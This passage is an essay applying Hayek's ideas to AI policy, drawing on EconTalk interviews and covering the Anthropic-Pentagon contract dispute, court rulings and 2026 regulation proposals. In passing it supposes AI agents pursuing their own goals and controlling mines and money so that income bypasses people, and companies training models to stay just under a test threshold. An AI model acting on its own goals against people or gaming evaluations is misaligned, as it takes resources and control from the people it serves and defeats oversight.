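Ball agreed about that danger but disagreed about the machine's limits. He had recently asked GPT-5.4 about a delicate professional matter and told it what he was thinking of saying. It advised against that and suggested an alternative, which he recognised as what he should have said. He also bet that if he put a moral question to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, he would prefer Claude's answer nine times out of ten. Roberts said this probably revealed more about Ball's opinion of Hegseth than of Claude.

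Roberts had a point, since the bet measures how often Claude agrees with Ball. The story about GPT-5.4 is better evidence, but against Roberts's claim about tacit knowledge. Ball knew roughly how he wanted to behave but had not managed to put it into words, and the model did it for him. The story doesn't show that the model could settle a conflict between people who want different things.

Roberts also reasons that if no calculation can answer a question, it has no answer, which does not follow. Whether a Secretary should jail a critic's children is a moral question, and most people would say it has an answer, although they reach it without calculating. Roberts himself said in the same interview that decisions about this technology probably shouldn't rest on the whims of one person in the department. An AI might learn to make good judgements of this kind if some are better than others, and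 if none are, it is hard to see how a human adviser would help.

His warning about trust applies either way. Suppose a mayor asks an AI for the best design for a street and gets one with a cycle lane and no parking. The design depends on how much a parking space is worth compared with a safer journey for a cyclist. If she treats the design as a factual finding, she makes a political choice without noticing it. She could ask how the AI weighted the two, or what design different weights would produce, but only if she realises that the answer depends on them.

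Ball was willing to suppose that AI would one day surpass Bismarck at strategy and Lincoln at writing speeches, but he considered automating politics a category error because politics is a relation between people. This is a firmer reason than Roberts's for leaving some decisions to humans, since it holds even if the machine's answers are better.

### An order that leaves people out

Roberts had concluded that an AI's power to "improve or control" a society would be limited, but these are different powers, and harming a society requires less knowledge than either. Running a city's electricity supply well requires knowing a lot about what people need and when, while an attacker who wants to cut it off only needs to know where the switches are. Similarly, in Roberts's own story about the Secretary, the Claude he imagined is very good at thinking of threats even though it can't tell whether a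 threat is right.

Displacing people does not require a plan either. A firm run by AIs could take customers from a firm run by people while knowing very little about society, as long as it charged less or worked faster.

Mowshowitz's picture of many AIs acting locally takes this further. AI agents that ran mines, factories and data centres and traded with one another could adjust to a shortage of tin just as Hayek's manufacturers do. But prices respond only to buyers who can pay. If a family can offer 20 cents for a unit of electricity and a data centre offers 50, the electricity goes to the data centre, which is how prices are meant to work. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* cites work by Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, who interpret Hayek's market process as an algorithm rather than a proof of laissez-faire. An algorithm for allocating tin can work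 well whoever the buyers are.

Cowen argued to Roberts that it would be "relatively hard" to reach an outcome in which most people are worse off. More goods mean lower prices, he said, and producing and selling them generates the income to buy them. He also expected new jobs in energy, medical trials and even law. This argument is strong as long as people own the AIs or do work the AIs need. But it implies only that somebody receives the income. In Mowshowitz's scenario, the AIs may pursue their own goals, and if they also control the mines and the money, most of the income need not go to people.

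Roberts told Cowen that he cared about more than goods and services, and hoped that people would still have work that gave them meaning and a chance to improve their lives. He worried about how quickly driverless vehicles might replace millions of drivers. Speed matters even more in a market of machines. A town can notice that its bakeries are closing and respond, but if AIs adjust to one another within seconds, the people watching them will always be acting on old information, as Hayek's central office would.

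*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* says that Hayek's argument also assumes competition and property rights. Prices cannot determine whether an AI may own a mine, sign a contract or keep what it earns, because trading in such things starts only after somebody has decided who may own them.

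## Pausing and regulating AI, from 2023 to the Pentagon dispute

In May 2023, besides asking people worried about AI for a model, Cowen objected to giving the state more power because of an uncertain risk. Uncertainty alone is a weak objection, since people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But insurance can cost too much, and a new state power may similarly have serious drawbacks because governments seldom give one up.

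The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further. According to the description of EconTalk's *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), released on 10 July, he thinks AI will make everything better "if only we get out of the way", because knowledge improves the results of every human activity. In June, Andreessen and Casado (2023) had discussed in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* why the free market should decide AI's future. Hayek's argument supports letting people try things, but it doesn't guarantee that everything they try will turn out well. Better knowledge can also help people do harm, such as burglars who learn more about locks.

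These conversations drew on Andreessen's essay of that month, in which he also borrowed a story from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported the bans because they profited from illegal sales. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit from rules that kept competitors out.

### A dial for control

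Zvi Mowshowitz found Cowen's and Andreessen's arguments surprisingly poor for such able people. His explanation was the "dial of progress", a metaphor for the idea that the public hears every argument about regulation as a vote for or against progress in general. People who believe this and also think that governments already block too many houses, power stations and medicines have a reason to oppose even a sensible restriction on AI, because they would expect a successful case for it to make houses harder to build.

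The public may be more selective about which technologies it accepts than the metaphor implies. France, for example, gets most of its electricity from nuclear power but bans farmers from growing genetically modified maize.

When Mowshowitz explained the dial on EconTalk in June 2023, Roberts revised the idea, saying that the dial measures control and that people want control whether or not it works. This fits his older complaint about politicians who treat an emergent order as if it had a thermostat. If he is right, public demand for AI regulation is not evidence either way about whether regulation would help. Similarly, patients who mistakenly demand antibiotics for a cold would also demand them for pneumonia, when they would be right to do so.

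Mowshowitz shares the distrust of regulation but makes an exception for extinction risk, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake of doing too little. By contrast, a city that restricts building too much or too little can change the rule later.

This exception is narrow. It doesn't support rules about chatbots' political opinions, for example, and it covers only measures that would lower the risk. A law that slowed careful companies and let careless ones overtake them might raise the risk. Excessive control can also be hard to undo. A government that used its authority over AI to entrench itself could be very hard to remove, so someone who worries about irreversible mistakes has to consider that one too.

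### Whether norms could do the work

A Hayekian who distrusts regulation can instead let norms emerge. On EconTalk in November 2025, Roberts and the political scientist Anthony Gill discussed why hotel guests take the shampoo bottles home but leave the towels. They argued that unenforced norms like this one are central to a flourishing society.

Roberts nevertheless doubts that norms will contain AI, because he thinks people will choose what is easy. A guest loses almost nothing by leaving a towel behind. Turning down help from an AI is more like refusing a cookie that is already on the table, which people often fail to do even when they have resolved to eat less sugar. A student who writes her own essay gives up an evening and may get a lower mark than classmates who used AI.

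The Amish, another of Roberts's examples, show that a community can refuse convenience. Each congregation decides together which technologies to accept, and some allow a shared telephone in a shed but not one in the house. But the members live close together, share a religion and can shun those who break the rules. People who use AI have few such ties or ways to enforce rules, and a company that held back from building it would help its competitors.

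Roberts also doubts that anyone can slow AI much. He has little to recommend because he expects little from either laws or customs. This is consistent with his usual trust in emergent order, since someone who holds that view can still predict that a particular order will turn out badly, as Roberts does with rush-hour traffic.

The race between AI companies also resembles traffic in that one company can't end it by stopping work, just as one driver can't clear the road by staying at home. In EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), released on 9 November, the biographer Walter Isaacson explains why the builders of AI feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause. A rule that bound every company could pause it, if governments could enforce the rule, including abroad. That is an argument for considering such a rule, although Roberts has not drawn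 this conclusion from the comparison.

### "All lawful use"

When Roberts interviewed Dean Ball on 12 March 2026, the government was seeking wider use of Anthropic's Claude, while Anthropic insisted on limits. Ball traced the dispute to the summer of 2024, when the Department of Defense under President Biden agreed to use Claude on classified systems for work such as analysing intelligence. The contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find, track and kill a target with no human involved. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million and kept both limits.

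That autumn the department, by then called the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful use". Anthropic gave up many of its other restrictions but kept these two. After months of argument, the department imposed a supply-chain risk designation, which bars military contractors from using a company's products in their military work. Microsoft, for example, could still use Claude in its offices but not to fulfil a Pentagon contract. Secretary Hegseth had threatened to go much further and bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Ball said the government had typically used the designation against companies from hostile countries.

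The limit on surveillance mattered because the law already permits a good deal. A weather app can legally record a phone's movements and sell the record. Ball told EconTalk that national security law often does not count an agency's purchase of such data as surveillance. Agencies could already combine several purchases into a detailed picture of someone's life, but this took so much analyst time that they reserved it for important targets. The law had protected most people's privacy only because analysts were scarce. AI would remove that unwritten protection by giving an agency, in effect, millions of analysts.

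Roberts mainly objected to arbitrary power. He asked whether Americans want their government "punishing and rewarding particular companies for any reason", and said he could not tell whether the motive was political, corrupt or personal. Ball added that merit could hardly be the reason, since Hegseth had said the department used Claude because it was the best.

Roberts saw the episode as part of a long decline in which the Constitution had gradually stopped constraining the government, and officials now asked "what can I get away with?" He did not blame Donald Trump alone, and suggested that one could trace the decline back to Franklin Roosevelt.

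Roberts also put the national security case to Ball, arguing that the Department of War has to keep Americans safe and that a company that restricts the department's lawful actions is in a sense making public policy. He gave an example he called absurd but useful, in which a private firm that sold the government a nuclear weapon surely could not withhold the warhead because it disagreed with the reason for a war.

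Ball thought nuclear weapons were a poor analogy for AI, but he accepted the point about contracts. He said the government could have made that point without trying to destroy Anthropic's business. He also criticized Anthropic, saying that if the two limits mattered so much, the company should have refused to sell until Congress had written them into law.

The usual free-market answer, which Roberts also gave, is that a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy something else. That was difficult in March 2026 because Claude was the only language model available on classified systems. But Ball pointed out that this could change, and the department had already reached at least an agreement in principle with OpenAI. A shortage of suppliers is a reason to find more, and punishing the best one does not help with that.

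Roberts had trouble fitting the case into a familiar category. He said Boeing is nominally private but depends so heavily on federal contracts that it is a kind of hybrid, and that American healthcare is a similar mixture. AI has great military value too, but it is also good for "seemingly everything". He thought the conversation would be very different if AI were useful only in war. He started from classical liberalism, the tradition of private property and limited government, but admitted that "it's not exactly clear how to apply it here".

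Classical liberalism is fairly clear about Anthropic's contract. The seller may refuse terms, the buyer may go elsewhere, and neither may ruin the other for declining. Roberts took a similar view, calling the Pentagon's approach heavy-handed and at odds with American traditions of private property and free expression. Classical liberalism gives less guidance about what the state may demand of an industry that could transform war and ordinary work, a question Roberts left open.

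### Roberts's prediction and the courts

At the end of the interview, Roberts said he would be "shocked" if the courts did not rule for Anthropic. He expected judges to see themselves as a defense against unconstrained executive power, as he thought Israeli judges had when the government and its critics fought over the Supreme Court's role before October 2023. Ball was more cautious, calling the courts the one functioning branch of government but noting that they rely on the executive to enforce their decisions.

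Federal courts disagreed over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

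So Roberts was right about one court and wrong about the other. He had also predicted, more generally, that courts and executives across the West would fight over what democracies are going to look like, and the litigation so far is consistent with that. Hayek would have expected the general prediction to be safer than predictions about particular courts. Roberts had a plausible theory of how judges see their role, but the outcome also depended on the law each court applied and the judges who heard the case.

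The appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This argument differs from the one about a private company making public policy, and it could apply to other suppliers. Ball had described OpenAI's agreement as relying on technical safeguards, such as a model that might recognise and refuse a request for mass surveillance. A company that can build in such a refusal can also influence its model. If every supplier could qualify as a risk on this ground, officials would have wide freedom to choose which one to punish, which was Roberts's worry in March.

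### Rules and discretion in the 2026 proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Cowen signed a different letter, "We Must Act Now", as did the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman, who usually favor a much larger role for government than he does. Writing for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Basharzad (2026) replied in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* that fear of new technology is not new. Cowen's signature doesn't show that he has dropped his objection to empowering the state, because people can agree that something must be done without agreeing on who should do it.

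Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training, and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain.

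EconTalk's descriptions of its episodes from 21 September to 30 November mention neither the plan nor Sacks's charge. The analysis that follows is therefore based on Hayek, and Roberts might not agree with it.

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that a government should act through rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its power and plan accordingly. He compared this to putting up signposts rather than ordering travellers down a particular road. But he did not think every regulation was a step towards central planning, and he accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, provided that the benefits outweighed the costs. His distinction therefore helps in judging how a government regulates AI, but it does not show that governments shouldn't regulate AI.

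The fixed wait is the part of Amodei's plan that comes closest to a Hayekian rule. A company could plan for the 60 or 90 days, and an official would not have to predict what a particular model would do. Nobody can know that 60 days is the right number, but drivers benefit from a speed limit even though nobody can calculate the ideal one. The difficulty is deciding when a model is "much stronger". If the law defined this by a test score, companies might train their models to stay just below it. If an official decided, the rule would again depend on discretion.

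The power to block training depends much more on discretion. To use it well, an official would have to forecast the behaviour of a system that does not exist yet, which is the kind of detailed prediction that Hayek distrusted. The official could also use it against a company for other reasons. On EconTalk in September, the economist Mike Munger recommended testing any new government power by replacing the word "government" with the name of the politician you trust least. For many of Anthropic's supporters, that name might be Hegseth, who could then halt training of the company's next model on the ground that it was risky.

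But rules also have a knowledge problem, because the people who write them have to anticipate the danger. A law passed in 2024 might have listed the tests a model must pass and missed a new danger that appeared in 2026. An inspector who examines the actual system can notice what legislators did not foresee. A compromise would let officials block training only on published grounds, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. This would restrain a malicious official more than a mistaken one, and it would work only if judges were willing to question claims about security.

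Sacks's charge is stronger against the assessments and resident evaluators than against the wait. A company with billions in revenue can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. The wait hurts the leading company most, since its rivals can use those weeks to catch up, so a market leader who wanted protection would have little reason to ask for it. A licence that only existing companies could realistically obtain would be much better evidence of capture.

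Amodei has an interest in the outcome, as Andreessen's bootleggers would. Sacks advises a government that has used its powers against Amodei's company. Neither man's position shows whether the plan would work. Roberts told Ball that regulation has historically restrained private companies or artificially strengthened them, and has often done a little of both. A law built on Amodei's plan could do the same.
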